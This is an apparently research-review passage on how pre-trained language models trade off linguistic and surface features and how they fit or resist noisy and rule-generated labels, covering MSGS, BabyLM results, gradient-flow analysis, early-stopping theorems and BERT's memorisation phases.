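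BERT and T5 scored above 99% on every true feature when they learned it in isolation, so their errors cannot come from an inability to learn those features. The feature pairs differ by degree in how easily a model can extract each feature, which makes the distinction between preference and ability less sharp. A model may be able to learn a feature but not use it because another feature that fits the labels is easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained on rewards instead of labels.

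This suggests that more pre-training text could create a linguistic preference by making grammar and meaning as easy to extract as the word "the". Yao and colleagues' results fit this account, since their checkpoints did better with weak labels when a linear classifier could better detect the relevant concept. But Lovering and colleagues compared pairs of features within finished models and did not vary the pre-training corpus. They also note that they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model's choice. Measuring description lengths for the MSGS features in the small RoBERTa models would help, because those models' preferences are already known.

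### Five million words of speech to children

If a model's preferences depend on how easily it can extract grammar, some kinds of text may teach it grammar faster than others. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, tested this with T5-type models, which take in one text and produce another. The main task was to turn statements into questions. In the training data, "The cats have seen the dog" becomes "Have the cats seen the dog?", which fits both the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and the rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "The cats that are sleeping have seen the dog". Moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical question "Are the cats that sleeping have seen the dog?"

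A model pre-trained on five million words of speech to young children moved the correct auxiliary in 73% of the test sentences. A model of the same design pre-trained on about ten million words of Wikipedia did so in 46%. In a wider comparison, models needed 100 million words of Simple English Wikipedia or ordinary web text to pass 50%, and a billion words of standard Wikipedia. Changing the kind of text therefore had as much effect as increasing the amount by a factor of ten or more. Mueller and Linzen suggest that speech to children helps because it repeats a small vocabulary in many contexts and is mostly short sentences with a clear structure.

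Some of the results are harder to explain. The score with 100 million words of Wikipedia was 27%, lower than with ten million, so more text did not always help. Adding the five million words of child-directed speech to that corpus gave a score of 20%, and adding them to 100 million words of web text lowered the score from 67% to 60%. The researchers consider these differences insignificant and suspect that the styles are too different for one model to combine. They also pre-trained each configuration only once, although they repeated the fine-tuning five times. The corpora ranked the same on a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, but it was so easy that most models scored close to 100%.

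Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, later compared results from several research groups and found no consistent benefit from child-directed speech. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of child-directed speech did as well on a broad grammar test as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Other networks trained on 9.6 million words from the same collection of children's conversations failed to learn the correct rule for questions. The 73% result may therefore depend on the T5 design or on details of the training.

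Mueller and Linzen also found that adding layers improved the scores on questions far more than widening the existing layers, even when both changes added the same number of parameters. Fewer layers alone might therefore weaken a model's preference for grammar, and the one-million-word model in the weak-label experiment had half as many layers as RoBERTa-base.

### Small corpora in the BabyLM challenge

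The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train the best language model on ten million or 100 million words, no more than a child might encounter. For the first round, in 2023, the organisers included six of the MSGS tasks, which set three linguistic features against the presence of "the" and against the order of "the" and "a". Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report the linguistic bias scores, with two much larger models for comparison:

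| Model | Pre-training corpus | Average score on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 |
| OPT-125M (organisers' baseline) | 100 million words | −0.39 |
| OPT-125M (organisers' baseline) | 10 million words | −0.45 |

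For each design that appears twice, the version trained on the larger corpus scores higher, in line with the 2020 study. Across designs, corpus size predicts very little about the score. ELC-BERT, trained on ten million words, scores higher than Llama 2, which was trained on about 200,000 times as much text. ELC-BERT's result was unusual, though, as Bazin and colleagues note that the large majority of entries preferred the surface features.

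The best small models were trained for a long time on small corpora. ELC-BERT, a version of BERT in which each layer receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers, was trained for more than 2,000 passes over the ten million words, or about 20 billion words in total. The baselines made 20 passes. Contextualizer recombined pieces of the corpus in new contexts 40 times, which produced as many training examples as a corpus of four billion words would. Long training on a small corpus therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a model through overfitting, and part of the apparent effect of corpus size in other studies could be an effect of compute. The winning models also differ from the baselines in architecture, so we can't tell from the competition how much each factor contributed.

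Scores differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. ELC-BERT with 100 million words scored 0.97 when the main verb competed with word order, and −0.51 when the "eager" construction competed with "the". Llama 2 scored −0.96 and 0.93 on the same two tasks. Each model prefers particular features over particular others rather than linguistic features in general, as one would expect if ease of extraction determines the preference within each pair.

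RoBERTa-base's scores fit poorly with the earlier study. On the task in the example above, the main verb against "the", it scored −0.95, so it followed "the" almost every time. It favoured the linguistic feature in the other two tasks with "the" (0.46 and 0.36). The organisers had removed all sentences with words that were rare in the ten-million-word corpus, and they warn against comparing the scores with earlier ones. Still, a preference that can disappear with a change of vocabulary or fine-tuning settings is not very robust. RoBERTa-base also did not rely on grammar more, even though it had the best score of these models on a test of grammatical knowledge, choosing the grammatical sentence in 87% of pairs, against 80% for ELC-BERT with ten million words.

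Newer BabyLM entries have no official MSGS scores. MSGS is not among the second-round tasks listed in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) or the 2026 tasks listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

### When one feature fits the labels better

MSGS differs from training on weak labels in a basic way. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks choose between features, uses two terms that help to describe the difference. A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the training label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. In MSGS without inoculation, both features have a predictivity of 100%, so only availability can decide between them. Labels from rules break this tie in favour of the rule:

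| Training data | Predictivity of the linguistic or true pattern | Predictivity of the surface feature or rule |
|---|---|---|
| MSGS, no inoculation | 100% | 100% |
| MSGS, 1% inoculation | 100% | 99% |
| IMDb with keyword labels | about 74% | about 100% |

Each mislabelled review fits the keyword rule and contradicts the true sentiment, so it works like an inoculation example in reverse. In MSGS, 100 counterexamples were enough to turn the ten-million-word models away from a surface feature. The IMDb training set has about 5,000 reviews that favour the keyword rule. A preference of the size seen in MSGS is unlikely to last long against that many examples, and RoBERTa-base's early lead does wear off.

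A preference could still determine which pattern a model fits first. Lovering and colleagues found that models often use an easy feature that is usually right over a harder one that is always right. They cite a well-known failure of BERT, which learned to judge that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share their words, although this was wrong for 10% of such examples in its training data. With weak labels, the true pattern usually matches the labels, while the labeling rule always does. The model can still fit the true pattern first if pre-training has made it easier to extract than the rule. This is plausible because "contains one of these nine words or phrases, including 'than this'" is an arbitrary list, while praise and complaint appear in all kinds of text.

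However, "beautiful" has a meaning that is relevant to the task, unlike a surface feature such as "the". A model that has learned to pay attention to meaning may therefore pick up the keyword rule faster, and MSGS doesn't test for this.

Warstadt and colleagues also scored their models later in training, after five passes through the data (about 3,000 steps), whereas the weak-label plots mostly cover 100 steps. Their scores show where a model ends up when nothing in the labels forces it to change, but not which of the two features it learned first. Neither they nor Lovering and colleagues tried counterexamples that favour the surface feature. MSGS would be well suited to this. One could let the surface feature set the label in 1%, 5% or 25% of the training sentences and score each of the 13 models every few steps.

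## Why gradient descent fits the general pattern first, and why the lead ends

Algebra shows how a model such as RoBERTa-base can fit the true pattern first and the labeling rules' errors later. For a linear model, we can derive this order exactly, and also when the true pattern's lead ends. That point differs a lot between random and patterned label noise.

### Strong and weak directions

A linear model multiplies each feature of a text by a weight and adds up the results. The features stay fixed, and training changes only the weights. Take n training texts with labels of +1 and −1. Write y for the list of labels and f for the list of predictions, which all start at zero. Suppose training reduces the squared error in steps so small that it becomes a continuous process, known as gradient flow. The predictions then change at the rate

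df/dt = K(y − f)

K is the kernel, a table with one entry for every pair of training texts. Each entry is the sum of the products of the two texts' features. An entry is large when the two texts have similar features, and it determines how far a training step on one text moves the prediction for the other.

Any such table has n perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) that K only stretches or shrinks. Each direction is a fixed pattern of positive and negative values across the training texts, and the factor L by which K multiplies it (the eigenvalue) is its strength. The error e along a direction changes at the rate −Le, whatever happens along the others, so

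e(t) = e(0) exp(−Lt)

A direction is strong when gradient steps on many texts change the predictions in the same way. If positive reviews have similar features, a step on one raises the prediction for all of them, and these effects add up over thousands of reviews. But if a single review has a flipped label, steps on similar reviews move its prediction away from that label. Clean labels therefore lie mostly along a few strong directions, provided the features suit the task. Random errors are unrelated to the features, so they spread over all n directions, most of which are weak.

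The table works this out for some invented strengths.

| Strength of the clean direction | Strength of the noise directions | Time t | Clean part fitted | Noise fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 50 | 99% | 5% |

The first row could be a model with good pre-training. If poorer pre-training leaves the clean direction at 0.1, the model needs ten times as long to fit the clean part equally well, and by then it has also fitted 39% of the noise. In the third row, the noise directions are ten times weaker too, and the model again fits 5% of the noise, because only the ratio of the two strengths affects how much noise it has fitted by that point. Pre-training can therefore protect a model by strengthening the clean direction or weakening the others, while speeding up both equally only shortens training.

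The same arithmetic shows when the model memorises a wrong label. Suppose that 26% of the labels in a two-class task are flipped at random, matching the error rate of the IMDb rules. The average label of a truly positive review is then 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and the strong direction moves its prediction towards that value. If the review is labelled −1, the weak directions have to supply the remaining −1.48. The prediction turns negative once they have supplied about a third of this, near t = 39 if their strength is 0.01. By then, a model with a clean strength of 1 learned the true pattern long ago, while one with a clean strength of 0.1 has only just finished learning it.

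### When the errors follow a rule

Two features are enough to model patterned noise. Let g be the true label of a text and s the label the rule gives it, both +1 or −1. The model trains on s. Let r be the correlation between g and s, which is the average of g × s if both classes are equally common. A rule that is right 74% of the time has r = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

The model predicts Ag + Bs, where A is the weight on the truth and B the weight on the rule. Each weight grows at a rate equal to the strength of its feature times the average product of that feature with the remaining error, s − Ag − Bs. Since g × g and s × s are always 1, this gives

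- dA/dt = Lg(r − A − rB)
- dB/dt = Ls(1 − rA − B)

where Lg is the strength of the truth and Ls that of the rule.

Where the rule is wrong, s = −g and the prediction is (A − B)g, so the model gives the true label on those texts only while A is larger than B. Where the rule is right, the prediction is (A + B)g, which always has the correct sign here. This small model is therefore 100% accurate while A is larger and 74% accurate afterwards. A real model has many more features, and its accuracy would decline gradually.

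Both weights start at zero, so A begins to grow at the rate Lg × r and B at the rate Ls. A leads at first only if Lg × r exceeds Ls. With r = 0.48, the truth must be at least 2.1 times as strong as the rule, because it agrees with the labels less often. If it is weaker than that, A never gets ahead.

The end state doesn't depend on the strengths. A and B stop changing only when A = r(1 − B) and B = 1 − rA. Together these give A(1 − r²) = 0, so A = 0 and B = 1 unless the rule is always right or always wrong. The truth helps predict the labels only while the model has not yet learned the rule. As B grows, the model relies on the rule instead, and the weight on the truth falls back to zero.

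Here is the full course of training for r = 0.48, Lg = 1 and Ls = 0.1. The strengths are again invented, and t does not correspond to a number of training steps.

| Time t | Weight on the truth (A) | Weight on the rule (B) | Prediction where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | true label |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.22 | true label |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | true label, barely |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.54 | rule's label |
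| 50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | rule's label |

The switch comes at about t = 5.2. With Lg = 0.2 and nothing else changed, the rule is ahead from the start. A fivefold increase in the strength of the truth is therefore enough to make a model more accurate than its labels for a while, when otherwise it never would be. This is roughly the difference between Zhu, Shen and colleagues' curves for their small models and for RoBERTa-base.

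Making the truth stronger still does not make the lead last much longer. The switch comes at 3.1 for Lg = 0.3, at 4.8 for Lg = 0.5, at 5.2 for Lg = 1 and at 5.1 for Lg = 10. If Lg is extremely large, A adjusts at once to r(1 − B), and the second equation becomes dB/dt = Ls(1 − r²)(1 − B). A and B are then equal at

t = ln(1 + r) / [Ls(1 − r²)]

which is 5.1 here. Lg has dropped out of the formula, so from this point only a weaker or a more accurate rule can prolong the lead. With Ls = 0.01, the limit is 51. With rules that are right 90% of the time and Ls = 0.1, it is 16. A stronger truth still has a benefit, because the model reaches its best state sooner and with a wider margin, but it can't hold off the rule indefinitely.

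### Theorems about early stopping

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that an actual neural network can ignore wrong labels early in training. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs form tight, well-separated clusters of similar size, and all inputs in a cluster share one true label.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, with a gap of at least δ between classes, and at most a share δ/8 of the labels in each cluster is wrong.
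- The network has one wide hidden layer, starts from random weights and trains on squared error, with its output layer fixed.

After a number of steps that depends on the clusters and not on the amount of data, the network predicts the true label for every input near a cluster centre, including training inputs with wrong labels. The proof follows the argument about strong and weak directions. The part of the clean labels that the network has not yet fitted lies along the strong directions, and the label errors lie along the weak ones. There are about as many strong directions as clusters.

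The tolerance of δ/8 is rather strict. With two classes at −1 and 1, it allows a quarter of the labels to be wrong, slightly less than the share of wrong labels in the IMDb set. With ten evenly spaced classes, it allows only one in 36. In practice the networks tolerated many more wrong labels. After the researchers replaced half of the MNIST digit labels with random ones, an early-stopped network still recovered the true label of nearly all the training images. They also found few strong directions in an image network for telling aeroplanes from cars. For 10,000 images, only 10 to 20 directions had a singular value (the square root of the strength as defined above) greater than a tenth of the largest.

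A further theorem in the paper explains the role of early stopping. To fit two almost identical inputs with different labels, the network has to turn a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output. This requires the weights to move at least a distance proportional to δ/ε, where δ is the difference between the labels and ε is the distance between the inputs. A network that stays near its starting weights therefore cannot fit such a pair.

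The wrong labels in these theorems need not be random, but they must be a minority in every cluster. Keyword rules can easily violate this condition. For example, reviews that call the pictures beautiful but complain about the plot may well form their own cluster, and the rule mislabels all of them.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) studied why the early phase ends in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They trained a linear classifier on two round clouds of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as points, and gave some points a label drawn at random from the two classes. They proved that the classifier first gets better at predicting the true classes of the wrongly labelled points, and later memorises all the wrong labels.

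With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from each example with respect to the model's logits is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the training label. At the start, the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so all examples have equal influence and the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the update. If 74% of the labels are correct, the wrong labels begin to outweigh the correct ones when the model's probability for the true class passes 0.74. At a probability of 0.95, the correct examples contribute a total of 0.74 × 0.05 = 0.037, while the wrong ones contribute 0.26 × 0.95 = 0.247, nearly seven times as much.

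This calculation does not depend on why the labels are wrong, but the effect of the errors on new texts depends on which way they pull the model. Random errors pull it in many different directions, so their effects partly cancel out on new texts. The reviews that a keyword rule has mislabelled all contain the keyword, so they pull the model in a shared direction, and their combined effect carries over to every new review that contains the keyword.

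Two newer theorems extend this analysis. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) finds the same two stages in a network whose features change during training. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy on mislabelled training images, measured against their wrong labels, first falls and then rises to 100%. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that in weak-to-strong generalisation, if data are plentiful and training stops in time, the stronger model predicts the true label for all its training examples, including those the weaker model got wrong. The two-feature model behaves the same way as long as A is ahead of B.

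However, the lead does not always end when the noise is random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 pictures of each, and added 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the car labels. Larger and deeper convolutional networks classified cats and dogs best after they had fitted every random label, and further training hardly made them worse. The results were similar when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs instead of cars.

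They then solved a kernel model exactly. Its kernel has one component that learns the shared rule, with strength μ₁², and another that can store individual labels, with strength μ⋆². If a share ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

Otherwise the error on new inputs keeps falling until the model has fitted every label. The threshold is 1.03 for ε = 0.1 and 0.41 for ε = 0.52 (26% wrong labels), so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. Even then the gains are small, amounting to fractions of a percentage point in one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map in detail.

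One explanation is that a model with enough capacity to memorize individual labels can fit the errors without changing its answers elsewhere, while a model with little capacity has to change the rule it uses across examples. In the two-feature model, keyword errors can't be memorized separately, because fitting them means learning the keyword rule.

### From a linear model to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes every layer of a language model, so the features are not fixed. The linear argument still applies if the weights move so little that the output changes linearly with them. The features of a text are then the gradient of the output at the pre-trained weights, which measures how much the output would change with each parameter. The kernel built from these features is called the neural tangent kernel.

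In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested how well this describes real fine-tuning. They define kernel behaviour as training in which the output changes almost linearly with the weights and the gradients stay almost the same as before training. They proved that very wide models behave this way when a prompt turns the task into filling a gap that the model can already fill well, such as "It was [great/terrible]" added to a review.

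They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, a classifier built directly from the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning, and 8 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour by thresholds the researchers chose by hand. Two of the 14 tasks, news topics (AG News) and question types (TREC), are also among the eight tasks in the weak-label experiment. With 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 82.1% on news topics, against 84.2% for fine-tuning. On question types it scored only 56.0%, against 80.3%, perhaps because the prompt was only a colon.

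However, the theorem does not cover the weak-label experiment, which used no prompt. Without one, the model starts with a new classifier with random weights, which cannot already be good at the task, as the theorem requires. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. So the linear equations are only a rough guide to the weak-label curves and their timing.

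Later work suggests the approximation can be better than this. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights and proves a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can then depart from its linear version. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse at the task. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a large language model changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. A change in size alone speeds up or slows down learning along all directions equally, so their order stays the same.

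In networks trained from scratch, the kernel changes during training. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) found that it becomes increasingly aligned with the labels, and that under heavy noise this alignment tends to peak when test accuracy does. The early phase may therefore reinforce the true pattern in a way that equations with fixed strengths don't capture.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, proved that when a sufficiently wide transformer is fine-tuned and training stops at the right time, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. The permitted training time depends on how far the pre-trained model is from the target, in line with the common practice of fine-tuning for only a few passes. But the theorem assumes that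 label errors average out to zero for every text, and errors from a keyword rule do not, because the rule gives a text the same wrong label every time.

### Whether pre-training strengthens the right directions

The argument so far does not establish whether pre-training gives the true pattern a stronger direction than the errors. The best direct evidence comes from images. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, studied pre-training that uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. They assumed that altered pictures from the same sub-class resemble each other and rarely resemble those from another sub-class. Under this assumption, the strongest directions in the network's features match the clean labels, and all the others are very weak. A linear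 classifier trained on these features then gives the true label for every training image, even if a large share of the labels have been flipped at random.

In measurements of a real network, only half of this held. Pre-training hardly improved the match between the strong directions and the clean labels, but it made the weak directions much weaker. The pre-trained network also took far longer to fit wrong labels when 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly flipped. This is the change in the third row of the first table, where the noise directions lose strength and the clean direction stays the same.

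*More Than a Toy* (2022) also studied images but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its pre-trained networks did better than randomly initialised ones because their strong directions matched the labels better, even though the strengths declined less favourably from strongest to weakest. The two papers used different measures, so they may not contradict each other, but they offer no shared account of what pre-training changes.

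Pre-training can also make a network fit random labels faster. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), an image network first trained on random labels later fit a second set of images faster, whether that set had real or random labels. The effect remained after the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size. In other settings, the initial training slowed the later training.

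A network's starting point also affects how quickly it fits wrong labels. Forouzesh and colleagues proved that a two-layer network first trained on cleaner labels has more error left after a given number of steps on random labels. A network that already predicts the true labels has to change its predictions more to fit wrong ones. Ordinary pre-training on text doesn't directly provide this protection when the classifier on top starts from random weights, because the model can't yet predict the task's true labels.

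The closest measurement for language models is in Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of a task, which is the smallest number of adjustable values with which fine-tuning can still do well. To do this, they restricted the model's weights to a random d-dimensional subspace around the pre-trained weights and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, needed only 896 dimensions to recognise paraphrases in a small dataset, and BERT-base needed 1,608.

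They also pre-trained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch for 200,000 updates and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily on all six, and it was lower for easy tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews, than for hard ones. This fits the idea that pre-training concentrates a task in fewer and stronger directions, although intrinsic dimension does not measure how strong the directions are.

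The run varied the number of updates and kept the corpus fixed. At the first measurement the model had processed about 10 million sequences, only twice as many as the shortest run of the ten-million-word models. We therefore can't tell from the falling curve whether fresh text or more training lowers the dimension. Sun and Raskutti measured how quickly the strengths fall off for several tasks in GPT-Neo, and the tasks with a faster fall needed fewer training examples. But they used a single pre-trained model, so we can use their figures to compare tasks but not corpora.

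None of the theorems includes corpus size as a variable either. They assume features in which the true classes already stand out. It is therefore a conjecture that pre-training on ten million words leaves the true pattern too weak to overtake a keyword rule, and that billions of words make it strong enough. The two-feature model shows only that such a difference would produce curves of the right shape. A few hundred reviews with both clean and keyword labels are enough to estimate each pattern's strength at every corpus size from the tangent kernels of Warstadt and colleagues' small models.

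The strength of the rule is the less certain of the two. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured only tasks with ordinary human labels, and more pre-training may strengthen keyword rules too. If pre-training made both the truth and the rule ten times stronger, the model in the second table would still start with a lead but lose it at t = 0.52 instead of 5.2.

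## How pre-trained models memorise random wrong labels

Random wrong labels lie mostly along weak directions, so a model should need many passes through the data to fit them. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) tracked pass by pass how BERT fit such labels. They also compared BERT with an identical network that had no pre-training, which can help show whether pre-training affects memorisation. They did not vary the size of the pre-training corpus.

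Their task was named-entity recognition, in which the model labels every word in a sentence as part of a person's name, an organisation, a location, some other name, or no name. The main dataset was CoNLL-03, the same news text that Zhu, Shen and colleagues labelled with rules. Tänzer and colleagues randomly permuted up to 50% of the training labels and fine-tuned BERT-base on the result. Since they knew which labels they had changed, they could score the model separately on those.

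### Fitting, settling and memorisation

In the first phase, fitting, BERT's scores on both the training and the validation sentences rose quickly. In the next phase, settling, both scores stayed almost level for several passes. This phase was shorter when more labels were wrong. In the last phase, memorisation, the training score rose again as BERT fitted the wrong labels, and the validation score fell.

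With 30% of the labels wrong, the validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The score plateaus during this phase, so the exact stopping point within it matters little for this kind of noise.

During the settling phase, BERT's accuracy on the wrong labels was below that of random guessing. This is a good sign because random guesses sometimes match the wrong label, which a model that predicts the true label never does.

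Accuracy on wrong labels later rose in steps. Tänzer and colleagues read the steps as evidence that BERT found no pattern in the errors and improved only by training on the same examples again. Fitting one random error doesn't help the model fit another, so it improves on each one only when it trains on that example again in the next pass.

The timing is further evidence that the drift towards the weak labels in the 2023 experiment was not memorisation. On CoNLL-03, BERT learned almost nothing new in its third and fourth passes through the data, and memorised the random errors after that. Zhu, Shen and colleagues' plots for the same dataset end within the first pass.

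The phases also appeared on JNLPBA, a dataset of biomedical text. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, found the same delay in a larger multilingual model for simulated errors, but not for real annotation errors. The sentiment results include only final scores. With 20% of Yelp labels flipped, the three models in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* scored between 90.7% and 91.6%, at most 3.7 points less than with clean labels, and the large losses came only when 40% were flipped.

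### Finding wrong labels from the loss

During the settling phase, BERT gives a low probability to most wrong labels, so their loss is high. Tänzer and colleagues used this high loss to detect wrong labels without needing any labels known to be clean. They fine-tuned BERT for four passes over the training data, recorded the loss on every training label, and chose the threshold that split the losses into the two tightest groups. They treated every label with a loss above the threshold as wrong.

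The first four columns below give their results on CoNLL-03. The last column follows from the others if the noise level is the share of wrong labels.

| Noise level | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels flagged | F1 | Correct labels flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.2% | 95.9% | 94.0% | 9 |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 10 |
| 30% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 8 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 11 |
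| 50% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 13 |

The F1 score rises with the noise level mainly because false alarms make up a smaller share of the flagged labels when more labels are wrong. The detector hardly gets better at recognising errors, and it raises slightly more false alarms per correct label at 50% noise than at 10%. Carefully annotated data commonly has a noise level of about 5%, where the same rate of false alarms per correct label would make about one in six flagged labels a false alarm.

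A few wrong labels had a low loss and escaped detection. The researchers suspect that BERT had already memorised them. Far more errors would escape detection if a model could predict them from the text, because it would fit them early and their loss would also be low.

### With and without pre-training

A BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase. Its training score and its accuracy on the wrong labels both rose continuously, and it performed worse overall than the pre-trained model. Tänzer and colleagues therefore attribute BERT's resistance to noise mostly to pre-training.

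That comparison holds the architecture fixed, unlike most of the evidence on language models, but it doesn't show what pre-training changes. The randomly initialised network may fit individual wrong labels faster than the pre-trained one. Or it may learn the task so slowly that it is still fitting the general pattern when it starts fitting the wrong labels, so the two phases overlap and no plateau appears. Both possibilities are consistent with the spectral explanation, which depends only on how fast the network learns the pattern relative to the wrong labels.

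Tänzer and colleagues also measured forgetting, which occurs when a model labels an example correctly after one training pass and incorrectly after the next. The table shows the share of learned examples that each model forgot at least once. The bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions.

| Model | CoNLL-03 | JNLPBA |
|---|---|---|
| bi-LSTM | 78% | 99% |
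| BERT without pre-training | 10% | 26% |
| Pre-trained BERT | 3% | 17% |

Pre-training reduced forgetting by about two thirds on the news text but only a third on the biomedical text, perhaps because general text helps less with protein names. Most of the difference between the bi-LSTM and BERT is not due to pre-training, since BERT without pre-training already forgot far less than the bi-LSTM. The bi-LSTM also had about 30 million parameters and a different training procedure.

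The example BERT forgot most often was the final "The" in "the third and final test between England and Pakistan at The", a sentence presumably cut off before "Oval". Annotators had labelled this "The" as part of a location. BERT learned and forgot that label 11 times in 50 training passes, each time returning to a label that is correct for "the" almost everywhere else. Such forgetting suggests that the common pattern is strong, but it doesn't show how long a model takes to fit a random error.

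The evidence on the effect of the amount of pre-training text is much weaker. The researchers repeated the noise experiment with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model with a modified architecture. Both went through the same phases as BERT, and RoBERTa resisted the wrong labels best of the three, even in the memorisation phase. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text than BERT, which is consistent with more text slowing memorisation. But RoBERTa was also pre-trained with larger batches, and the researchers fine-tuned all three models with the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. DeBERTa does better than RoBERTa on public benchmarks but resisted the noise less well, so a better model doesn't necessarily resist noise better.

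Comparing three finished models can't establish whether more pre-training text delays memorisation relative to learning the task, and Tänzer and colleagues didn't test a series of corpus sizes. Their experiment would be easy to repeat with Warstadt and colleagues' small RoBERTa models, which were pre-trained on one million to one billion words. This would involve flipping 30% of the CoNLL-03 labels, fine-tuning each model, and counting how many passes the plateau lasts between the end of fitting and the start of memorisation. If the plateau grew with the corpus among models of equal size, that would be direct evidence of a delay. At present, we know only that a BERT pre-trained on billions of words has a plateau and one without pre-training has none.

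### Pre-training on images

Research on images had already linked pre-training with resistance to random label errors. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 11 levels of label corruption, from none to complete, in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). They summarised the results as the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average test error across the levels. Pre-training on shrunken ImageNet photographs reduced this area from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100.

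Earlier training on the CIFAR-10 categories can't be the reason. When the researchers removed 153 related ImageNet classes and pre-trained the networks again, the figure for CIFAR-10 was 14.5%.

A more serious problem is that the pre-trained networks made 10 passes over the corrupted labels while the others made 100, by which time a network can memorise a great deal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stopping early. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make this point when they say that pre-training is useful because a network then needs only a short period of fine-tuning. The benefit is real in practice either way, but the comparison is weak evidence that pre-training slows memorisation.

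Tänzer and colleagues found no plateau when they fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. The network began to memorise the wrong labels immediately. They used BERT's optimiser and settings, which may not have suited an image network. Still, pre-training alone apparently doesn't guarantee a plateau. Whether one appears may depend on how much of the new task the pre-trained features already cover, or on something particular to language models.

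### The cost for rare classes

A model that is slow to fit isolated examples also has trouble learning from the correct ones. Tänzer and colleagues removed all but 5 to 95 of the CoNLL-03 sentences that contained a location. BERT still fitted the remaining training sentences, but with fewer than about 25 it failed to recognise locations in new text. Above that number, its score rose rapidly and levelled off at around 100 sentences. On the biomedical data, it needed almost 50 sentences to begin recognising a rare class.

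During training, 15 sentences with a rare class look much like 15 sentences with random errors, because in both cases a few labels disagree with what the common patterns predict. Models may therefore resist noise and miss rare classes for the same reason, and a loss-based detector would probably flag many correct labels from a rare class as wrong. The researchers didn't test the detector on such data. The problem matters for weak supervision because a labelling function that matches very few texts may be the only source of labels for a small class.

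A different output layer partly remedies BERT's difficulty with classes that have few examples. ProtoBERT computes the average internal representation of each class and gives a word the class with the nearest average, which is usable even when the class has few examples. With 15 training sentences containing locations, ProtoBERT scored 40 F1 points higher than ordinary BERT on locations. On the full CoNLL-03 dataset, the two were almost equal (89.9 against 89.4). The researchers did not report whether ProtoBERT keeps BERT's resistance to wrong labels. It might not, since a few errors can considerably shift the average of a small class.

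### Where the memorised labels are stored

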